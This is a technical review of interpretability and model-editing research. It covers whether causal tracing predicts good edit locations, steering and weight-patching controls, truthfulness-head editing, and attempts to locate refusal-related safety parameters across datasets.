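Tracing is used to find where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is a different question from where a change can best override that information. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer might outweigh what five or ten others contribute.

In the invented model, for example, component A has the same value on both prompts, so restoring it has no effect. But permanently raising A from 2 to 4 raises the corrupted output from 2 to 4, the clean value. A is therefore a good place to change the output, although its value doesn't distinguish the prompts. The same change also raises the clean output from 4 to 6. ROME ties each edit to one subject's key to avoid this kind of side effect.

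Hase and colleagues summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they note a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that the poor correlation between tracing results and editing success does not count against tracing as a way to find where a model carries a fact. It also credits tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Tracing may have helped researchers choose the token, even though it did not help them choose the layer.

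### Choosing layers in newer models

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each of its models, including Llama-3.1-8B. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas and descriptions of rules to layers 2–4 of GPT-J, and particular instances of those rules to layers 13–15. It edits the two groups of layers separately. Showing that layers chosen by tracing are good ones to edit requires comparing them with other layers.

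Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, made that comparison with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, then looked for the single layer that worked best across a whole dataset. This fixed layer usually came close to choosing the best layer separately for each fact. The gap was largest on a dataset called WikiBio, for which they also report the accuracy of edits at the layer chosen by tracing:

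| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer for the dataset | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The first two rows have an advantage because Datta and colleagues chose those layers by looking at the test results. But they report that a layer that works well on one dataset also tends to work on others. In these two cases, one layer worked well for most facts, and tracing did not identify it.

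Their own method uses gradients related to both the model's existing answer and the desired new one, so unlike tracing, it takes the intended change into account. They report that, across several models and editing methods, it identifies better layers to edit than tracing does.

Park and Jo found that whether locating a fact shows where to edit it can depend on the model. They studied masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of always predicting the next one. In one, LLaDA, the layers with high average tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edit success did not follow the same pattern.

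Poor localization does not seem to explain the mismatch in Dream. Park and Jo also located facts with gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero, and both rankings of Dream's layers correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from tracing. The three methods agreed on where the model recalls facts, but edit success followed a different pattern across the layers. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

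They also found that choosing a good location does not guarantee a successful edit. Edits with one-token answers worked in both diffusion models and ordinary ones, but edits with longer answers failed far more often in the diffusion models. The edit had been calculated only for a completely hidden answer, whereas a diffusion model reveals a long answer in stages. Including the partly revealed stages in the calculation restored much of the performance.

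Tracing did somewhat better in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which edited Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. Choosing layers by tracing, rather than always editing the last three, raised the success rate from 94.77 to 95.22 and one measure of generalization from 70.90 to 75.01. One measure of side effects got worse, falling from 19.83 to 17.43. The last layers are a weak alternative, so this result does not show that tracing beats a well-chosen fixed layer.

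### Edits aimed at fact lookup

Changing a model's answer to a prompt is easier than removing the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localization helps with removal if it identifies what components do, not only how much they affect the output. They distinguish fact lookup, in which MLP blocks add information about a subject to the residual stream, from extraction, in which later components turn that information into an answer. An edit to extraction could leave the old fact available to other prompts.

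They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset lists 1,567 athletes and which of three sports each plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. The other dataset, CounterFact, has too many possible answers for probing, so they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLP blocks that act most strongly through those components.

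The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components, training the model to give new answers while keeping its other facts and general language ability. They mainly compared this with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, fine-tuning random components, and fine-tuning the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters.

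When Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports of selected athletes and tested them with multiple-choice questions, lookup edits beat the other localized edits by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining brought back as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

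Probes also detected much less trace of the old sport in the early layers after lookup edits. This is weaker evidence, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose those layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem.

The advantage of lookup edits depended on the task. When the edits changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most ways of choosing components did about equally well. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice and reworded questions, but retraining recovered almost none of the original facts whichever components were edited, so the retraining test could not distinguish the methods.

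These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing, and found that edits guided by tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their positive result concerns a different kind of localization and a more demanding goal. It also relies on manual analysis, and they needed a different procedure for each dataset to find the lookup layers.

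### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching can give a component a high score because it gathers signals from earlier components, even if its own weights contribute little to the capability. To separate the two, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and keep the prompt the same. The component's score is the share of the gap between the models that this closes:

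score = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

F measures how closely the model's internal state points in a direction associated with following the instruction. This direction is the average difference that the instruction makes to the trained model's residual stream. If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after the patch, the component scores (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2), or 0.2.

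For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations from the trained model mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, whereas copying weights mainly identified MLP neurons in the early layers. The two sets overlapped little. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it, while copying the early neurons' weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the capability and that the heads gather and route what the neurons supply.

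They also traced backwards from the most important heads to the neurons that feed into them, and found substantial overlap with the neurons chosen by weight patching. The two rankings are not fully independent, however, because both use the same weight changes between the two models.

Weight patching also helped to change models. Copying the top 5% of components into the base model recovered much of the trained model's ability to follow instructions, and components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. This test favours weight patching because it copies weights, and weight patching selects components by the effect of doing so. Sun and colleagues then used the scores to merge models specialized in code, mathematics and instructions, and their merged models had the best average performance in three of four combinations. None of the competing methods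 used activation patching scores, so these results do not show that locating a capability in weights works better than locating it in activations.

Scoring individual neurons exactly with this method took about 20 days of computation for a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds but found only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons identified by the exact scores. Sun and colleagues studied six kinds of instruction and did not edit facts. Their method also needs a second model that already has the desired capability, so it cannot show where to write a fact that no available version of the model has learned.

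## Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located

Researchers often edit a component, see the behaviour change as intended, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. Hase and colleagues warn that such an experiment does not show whether editing that component was necessary, or whether editing another would have worked better. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference directly and found that editing randomly chosen attention heads could make a model as truthful as editing the heads an earlier method had selected.

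### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

The earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. Wang and Veitch repeated it on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

ITI trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To the output of each selected head it adds

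α × σ × u

Here u is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α is a strength the analyst chooses. Two judge models then score the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main measure multiplies the two average scores, so a model cannot do well by giving empty answers.

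With these vectors, the 16 ITI heads scored significantly higher than random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect. These results may not show that the 16 heads are special, because ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the vector for that head will be noisy, and the edit may fail for that reason.

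### Training the best edit for each location

Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to the same question. The training method, IPO, minimizes

loss = ( log[ (p₊ / p₊⁰) / (p₋ / p₋⁰) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

where p₊ and p₋ are the edited model's probabilities for the true and false answers, and p₊⁰ and p₋⁰ are the unedited model's. At τ = 0.1, the lowest setting they tried, the loss is zero when the edit multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 148.

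In each layer with a chosen head, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

(a · o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads h)

The vector o joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and head h writes to the stream through the matrix W_h. Training finds a and b_h. The vector b_h determines what the edit writes through head h, and a · o determines how strongly it writes at each token.

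For comparison, they trained the same kind of edit with all 1,024 heads available. They describe this as fine-tuning the full model, but it changes only the matrices through which attention writes to the residual stream, not the MLP blocks.

### Random heads and single heads

At the 16 ITI heads, the trained edit was much better than ITI's own vectors and about as good as the edit with all heads available. However, trained edits were often just as good at random sets of 16 heads, the same sets where ITI's vectors had failed. Wang and Veitch give the scores only as charts, without exact values.

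Sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so they also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the edit with all heads available, and none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work this well, but with only 24 tests, the number could plausibly be from 70 to 430. The other 19 did worse, so location affects how well a single-head edit works.

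Editing succeeded at each of these five heads, so a successful edit does not show that a behaviour is located only at the edited component. If it did, truthfulness would be located only at the first head and also only at the second, which is impossible.

However, the edits are less local than they sound. The method restricts b_h to the chosen heads but does not restrict a, which can read from every head in the layer. An edit that writes through one random head can therefore use information about truth from the other 31, which may include an ITI head.

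In an earlier study, *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) avoided this problem by training a constant vector for each chosen head, so the edit could not take information from other heads. They edited 3% of the heads in three models and measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. LoFiT selects heads by first training a scaling factor for every head, then keeping the heads with the largest factors.

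| Model (heads edited) | Unedited | ITI vectors at ITI heads | Trained vectors at random heads | Trained vectors at ITI heads | Trained vectors at LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (16) | 31.5% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2-7B (32) | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-13B (48) | 29.1% | 32.7% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Trained vectors at random heads produced 94%, 63% and 92% of the gain from trained vectors at ITI heads. Much of the ITI heads' apparent advantage therefore disappears when every location gets a trained edit.

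Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of heads matters, and the gap of 10.5 points for Llama 2-7B supports this conclusion. Wang and Veitch also found a slight advantage for the ITI heads on multiple-choice questions, though not on answers the model generated. The two studies disagree mainly about what the advantage means. A head can be a better place to train an edit without being where the unedited model computes whether a statement is true.

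### How many heads can steer one output

Edits succeed at so many locations because later components respond only to the running total in the residual stream, which does not record which head supplied which part.

In Alpaca-7B, each head turns 128 numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it can write only within a 128-dimensional part of the residual stream. Suppose pushing the stream in some direction d makes the answers more truthful. If a head's 128 dimensions had a random orientation, the closest direction it could write would typically have a cosine of √(128/4096), or about 0.18, with d. The head could push the stream as far along d as a head that could write d exactly by writing a vector about 5.7 times as long, and the IPO loss does not penalize long vectors.

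Most of this longer vector points away from d. If that part has little effect on later layers, the two heads steer the output in much the same way. Otherwise, the edit has side effects or fails, which may be why 19 of the 24 single heads did worse. The calculation shows only that a wide choice of locations is unsurprising, because real heads do not have random orientations and a write in an early layer passes through more processing than one in a late layer.

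### Where control is possible and where the model computes

A trained edit can make a location produce behaviour that it never produces in the unedited model. For example, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) installed a new rule, "after A, say B", in one spare component, and tried this at twelve depths in the model. A successful edit of this kind cannot show where the rule was before, because the edit put it there. It shows only that the location can be used to control the output.

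Wang and Veitch say that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable, but their experiment does not establish this. If random heads pass a test as often as the heads chosen by ITI, the test cannot distinguish between them. The model could still process truth in the ITI heads, even if trained edits also succeed at other heads.

ITI's weaker vectors did distinguish the heads, because they depend on differences already present in each head's outputs. But the probes had already measured those differences. The edit's success shows that pushing the outputs along them can change the answers, and adds little evidence that the model normally relies on them.

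The kind of location someone needs depends on how they intend to use it. Wang and Veitch point out that someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. Someone who only wants more truthful answers can use any location that works.

### Edits that use natural values

An edit can avoid creating new behaviour by giving a component only values that it takes on ordinary inputs. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this on a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question concerns someone or something the model does not know. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.

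Steering strongly with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, but that edit covered several tokens and pushed the feature far beyond its usual range. For a fairer comparison, Che and Li changed the feature at only one token. Setting it near the top of its usual range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. Setting it to the far higher value it reached under steering raised the share by 12 points.

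They also swapped natural values between matched prompts, either putting the value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not (installation) or doing the reverse (removal). In a third test, rescue, they disrupted an earlier part of the model and restored the value later on. The table shows the share of the natural difference in behaviour that each swap accounts for, and the share of the disruption that rescue reversed.

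| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 147 features for verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Published unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

The agreement features pass all three tests, so natural-value edits can provide good evidence of location. Installation alone is not enough, because installing the Llama direction's natural value can produce nearly the whole behaviour, but replacing that value barely reduces the behaviour. The model may carry the same information elsewhere, or later components may compensate, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do.

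Using natural values answers part of the objection by ruling out effects that appear only at extreme values of the edited component, but the rest of the run may still be abnormal. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which edits depended on them.

They then trained edits to change which pronoun the model chose. When the planted pathways caused visibly abnormal activity in later neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied mostly on those pathways. Checking how natural the edited activation looked did not expose these misleading edits. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures performed worse than chance at detecting them, because the misleading edits tended to look more natural than the others.

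A better check forces later neurons to stay within their usual ranges and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. It worked well except when each neuron was already within its range and only the combination was unusual. It flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% of successful edits of one trained kind on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in some ordinary models, but the check cannot rule out those that rely only on unusual combinations.

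### Testing what the model does with the edited value

An edit is stronger evidence when later computation uses the new value correctly. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They changed the internal representation of one written state but left the visible text unchanged.

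In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits in other directions. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured one answer.

In the first version, a standard steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that represented the state. Someone who saw only the output could think the two edits changed the same thing.

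Shih and colleagues also steered Qwen to put verbs in the past tense and Llama to translate from English to Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change at that point in the model for Qwen, and 26 times as long for Llama. At full length, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in natural activations at every layer from that point onwards. Shortened to the natural length, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. Patching in the natural activation at the steered layer alone also had almost no effect.

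The state-tracking test needs a known rule for what should happen next, which is easy to supply for a sequence of moves but much harder for truthfulness.

### Controls for edit-based evidence

The most useful control is to train the same kind of edit at many random locations, because one comparison is not enough. *Keel* (2026), in which a frontier model edits the weights of a vision-language model, reports that strengthening one attention head improved accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, while an equally large change to the neighbouring head lowered it. The frontier model took this as evidence that the effect was specific to that head. But in Alpaca-7B, where editing any one of perhaps 200 heads would work, a randomly chosen comparison head would still fail 79% of the time.

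Comparing effects per unit of edit size helps identify locations where an edit works only because it is very large. However, a component can score highly on this measure even if it never normally influences the output. Suppose one head needs an edit vector of length 4 to make an answer truthful and another needs one of length 20. The first head is the more efficient place to edit. But if its output is the same for true and false answers while the second head's output differs, then of the two, only the second can be helping the model tell them apart.

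The control edits must also be able to have an effect. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) steered an AI agent to reduce how often people needed to intervene. Its random features changed nothing, but they were inactive on the test cases, so this is little evidence of specificity. A direction for writing style reduced interventions by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction meant to control the behaviour. In the Qwen past-tense test, three other directions of equal length also did better than the steering vector. Two came from the natural activation changes for the same task, but the third was a steering vector for a different task. A random direction did much worse.

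The side effects of different edits are easiest to compare when all the edits achieve the same intended change. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) adjusts the strength of each edit to meet this condition, then measures how much the model's predictions change where the edited unit is inactive. An edit with fewer side effects gives better control and is somewhat better evidence that the component is specialized, but it does not show that the unedited model uses the component to produce the behaviour.

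These controls also matter for deleting knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that changing a localized set of parameters effectively removes the knowledge. To show that a model depends on a component, researchers need a removal test as well as a successful edit, and they need to check whether later components compensate for the removal. If the behaviour survives when the component's natural signal is removed and nothing compensates, the edit shows only that the behaviour can be controlled from that component.

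## Safety parameters identified from ten different datasets

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the new training data are harmless. If a small set of parameters controlled refusal, a developer could hold it fixed and let users train the rest. Several research groups claim to have found such a safety region, but their definitions range from scattered individual weights to whole layers. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of four published methods finds the same region when the prompts change. The regions overlapped only partly for three of the methods, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce the fourth.

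### Three criteria for a safety region

Li and colleagues propose that a useful safety region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing or constraining the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- Locality: doing so leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region, even if each covers a different kind of harm.

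Earlier studies had tested the first two conditions to some extent, but not the third. A region can meet the first two and fail the third if the model is redundant, as when a search of the invented model returns B one time and C another. A region can also meet the third merely because its weights matter for every kind of text, so a search will find them whatever the prompts are about.

The third criterion is strict because Li and colleagues expect an ideal method to give an overlap of exactly 1. Even if a model had a single true region, a method would not recover it exactly from a sample of 128 prompts. Resampling the prompts similarly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found. A model might also use partly different weights to recognize fraud and violence but still have a common mechanism for refusing both.

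### How the four methods choose parameters

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, score individual weights with two formulas from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting unimportant weights. They apply the formulas to harmful requests paired with refusals:

SNIP score of a weight w = average over examples of |w × ∂L/∂w|

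Wanda score of a weight w = |w| × ‖x‖

L is the loss on the refusal, which is lower when the model gives the refusal a higher probability. The list x contains the values that w multiplies while the model processes the refusals, and ‖x‖ is its overall size. SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero, so it resembles attribution patching with zero as the replacement. Because SNIP ignores the sign of the change, a weight that makes refusal less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. Wanda gives high scores to large weights with large inputs and does not use the loss.

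The two formulas can rank the same weights differently. Suppose one weight is 2, with an input size of 10 and a slope of 0.001, and another is 0.1, with an input size of 5 and a slope of 0.4. Their scores are 0.002 and 0.04 under SNIP, and 20 and 0.5 under Wanda.

The other three methods work on larger units or on a separate set of weights:

- SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, which it calls neurons, by how much the model's internal representation changes without them. For each harmful request it takes the 1,000 or 2,000 highest-scoring neurons in each matrix, then keeps only those selected for every request in the dataset.
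- NLSR works on LoRA weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to them. NLSR trains a strongly safety-aligned version of these matrices, compresses it to a lower rank and keeps the largest 20% of the entries.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers. It first finds where the model's internal states for harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge. It then refines the boundaries by adjusting the strength of candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?"

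### Overlap across ten datasets

For each method, Li and colleagues started with the safety dataset from its original paper. For the three methods other than SafeLayer, they sampled nine more datasets of the same size from a public collection of safety questions. Each dataset covered several kinds of harm and had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They then calculated the Jaccard index of all ten resulting regions together.

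They also found a utility region for each method by applying the same scoring to ordinary instructions. The last column gives the overlap after they subtracted this region from all ten safety regions. The ranges cover three or four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after subtracting the utility region |
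|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA weight | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues call most of these overlaps low to moderate, but they are enormous compared with chance. If ten regions each contained a random fraction p of the weights, their expected overlap would be about

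p¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

For p = 1%, the expected overlap between ten random selections is about 10⁻¹⁹, so ten such selections from a 7-billion-parameter model would almost certainly have no weight in common. SNIP's overlap at that cut-off was 0.29 for Llama-2-7B. Even NLSR's overlap of 0.01 for Mistral is far above the 10⁻⁷ expected from random selections of 20%.

An index of 0.29 also indicates much less disagreement among ten regions than it would between two. Suppose each region contains 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 found in no other region. The ten regions then contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 different weights, so the index is 80/280, or 0.29, while the index for any two of them is 80/120, or 0.67. But the ten-way index could also be 0.29 if only about 31 of each region's 100 weights were common to all ten, provided that most of the others appeared in several regions. We therefore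 cannot tell from the index alone whether the common weights make up most of each region or less than a third of it.

The common weights may not be specific to safety, even though the regions overlap more than chance would predict. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input. The magnitude is the same for every dataset, so large weights tend to score higher whatever the prompts are. SafeNeuron keeps neurons that score highly on every harmful request, which would include neurons that matter for all text. Ten datasets of recipes or mathematics questions would be a better baseline than random weights. If their regions overlapped as much as the safety regions do, safety would not explain the consistency.

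The NLSR figures have another problem, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. Swapping two columns of B and the corresponding rows of A moves the entries but leaves BA unchanged. So two training runs could make the same change to the model but appear to have different safety regions. This might contribute to the result for Mistral, though it doesn't explain why the other two models weren't affected.

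### What the common parameters do

For SNIP on Llama-2-7B, removing any weights in the top 2% for utility from the top 1% for safety lowered the overlap between datasets from 0.29 to 0.18. Li and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the parts of a region that contribute only to safety are less consistent across datasets.

Subtracting the utility region can lower the ratio without adding any disagreement. Suppose the ten safety regions contain 100 weights altogether and 29 are common to all ten, a ratio of 0.29. If the utility region includes 14 of those 29 and 4 of the other 71, subtracting it leaves 15 common weights out of 82, or 0.18. Fewer weights are now missing from at least one safety region (67 instead of 71), but the ratio is lower because the subtraction removed a larger share of the common weights.

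The size of the fall reveals something else about the common weights. If a is the overlap before subtraction and b the overlap after it, then

share of common parameters in the utility region ≥ 1 − [b/(1 − b)] / [a/(1 − a)]

This minimum applies when the subtraction removes nothing except common parameters. If it removes others as well, the share must be higher to produce the same fall. Applying the formula to one model for each method gives:

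| Method and model | Before | After | Common parameters also in the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B (top 1% safety, top 2% utility) | 0.29 | 0.18 | at least 46% |
| Wanda, Llama-2-7B (same cut-offs) | 0.57 | 0.27 | at least 72% |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.16 | at least 88% |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 | at least 86% |

If the common parameters were unrelated to ordinary instructions, about 2% of them would be in the utility region for SNIP and Wanda, and about 20% for NLSR. The common safety parameters are therefore largely ones that the model also uses for ordinary requests. Wei and colleagues anticipated this, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful and write a refusal.

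Some agreement among the safety datasets remains after utility weights are subtracted. When Li and colleagues subtracted the top 9% of utility weights instead of the top 2%, the SNIP overlap for Llama-2-7B fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, which is still far above chance. Some weights therefore recur across all ten safety datasets without being among the top 9% for ordinary instructions. The overlap index does not show how many, and a weight just outside the top 9% could still matter for ordinary use.

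Other studies also found that safety and general ability overlap in the weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports safety neurons that were consistent across trials but overlapped heavily with helpfulness neurons. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for utility. The overlap was large in some layers, and lower in MLP blocks than in attention.

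Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the directions in which training changes the weights, using five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the main directions of each change and measured

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ contain the two sets of directions and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space that the other spans, and 0 if the two are at right angles. For random directions in a space of d dimensions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

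Ponkshe and colleagues found that the updates from alignment training, training on mathematics and training on unsafe answers all overlapped more than expected by chance. The mathematics and unsafe updates overlapped most, but if there were a distinct safety subspace, the alignment and unsafe updates should have overlapped most. The mathematics and unsafe training runs started from the same aligned model, which could explain some of their similarity. But when the researchers trained base models specifically to be safe, the safety update was still closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one. They found no linear subspace that was specific to safety.

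Ponkshe and colleagues' result does not rule out a distinct set of safety weights. Two updates could each change one weight, in the same row of a matrix but in different columns. The paper's measure would give an overlap of 1 because both updates alter the same output direction, even though they share no weights and so have a Jaccard index of 0.

### Where the datasets came from

Li and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time to see whether the overlap stabilised. They did this with SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B after subtracting the utility region. Adding the last dataset lowered the overlap by 3.3% when it was one of the nine from the public collection, and by 23.7% when it was the one from the original paper.

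The final overlap depends only on which ten datasets are included, so it is 0.19 in either order, and the larger drop shows that the original dataset is unlike the rest. The other nine had an overlap of about 0.25 before it was added, and pairs that included it had an index at least 0.10 lower than any other pair. However, its average meaning, measured with a text-embedding model, differed only slightly from that of the others. Regions found with questions from a single collection seem to be approaching a stable overlap, but adding a second source can still change them noticeably.

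To study the effect of subject matter, Li and colleagues built datasets that each contained one kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda they used cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence, and for SafeNeuron they used 12 categories. They measured whether categories with more similar questions led to more similar regions. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

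The evidence for SNIP and Wanda is weaker than these correlations suggest, because five datasets form only ten pairs. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B, none of the correlations was significant at the 5% level, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.13. Each dataset also appears in four of the pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and even the smaller p-values for Wanda are probably too low. SafeNeuron's weak correlation is more informative because its 12 datasets form 66 pairs. Similarity of subject matter accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in overlap there.

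Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more agreement across kinds of harm, though they looked for weights that help produce harmful answers rather than weights that help produce refusals. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions. Their method excludes weights that matter for ordinary instructions, which partly explains the low overlap with trivia. The exclusion does not explain the overlap between malware and physical harm, which is evidence that the two share weights other than general-purpose ones.

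### The layer method

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) claims to confirm that safety layers exist and to offer a general method for finding their range. Li and colleagues reproduced the first half of its procedure. In each of four models, the internal states for harmful and ordinary requests were close together in the first layers, moved apart in the middle layers and then stopped diverging. These phases occurred at nearly the same layers across ten datasets.

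This is evidence of a stable location, but not necessarily one for safety. Harmful and ordinary requests differ in subject matter, and questions about cooking might separate from questions about chemistry in the middle layers too. Comparing two harmless topics would show whether the pattern is specific to harm.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second half, which sets the exact boundaries. The original code for deciding whether a model had refused was unavailable, so they tried both keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater (Cohen's kappa was at least 0.88 for every model), but neither approach gave the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model.

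They then ran the procedure on three datasets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The number of refusals should peak at the last safety layer, but Llama 2 had peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and Llama 3 at layers 13, 16 and 28. Gemma and Phi-3 also showed no consistent boundary. A difference in the missing code could explain why the published counts did not match, but it would not explain why the boundary moved between datasets, since Li and colleagues used the same judge throughout.

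### Agreement between methods

Li and colleagues compared each method only with itself, so none of these overlaps measures disagreement between methods. SNIP and SafeNeuron could each be perfectly consistent across datasets and still identify different parameters. Comparing them would require a common unit. One could, for example, count how many of SNIP's weights lie in the rows and columns that SafeNeuron selects, and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

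Orgad and colleagues made one direct comparison between two sets of refusal-related weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one found with their own approach and the other with that of Wei and colleagues. The two sets had similar effects on the model but overlapped by only 0.02%, which looks like clear evidence that different methods find different parameters.

However, the set from Wei and colleagues' approach is about 2,600 times as large as the other, so the Jaccard index could not exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.04%. If the reported 0.02% overlap is a Jaccard index, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. If it is instead the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger one, the sets barely overlap. Orgad and colleagues use the Jaccard index for their other overlaps but do not specify the measure here.

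### Whether a safety region exists

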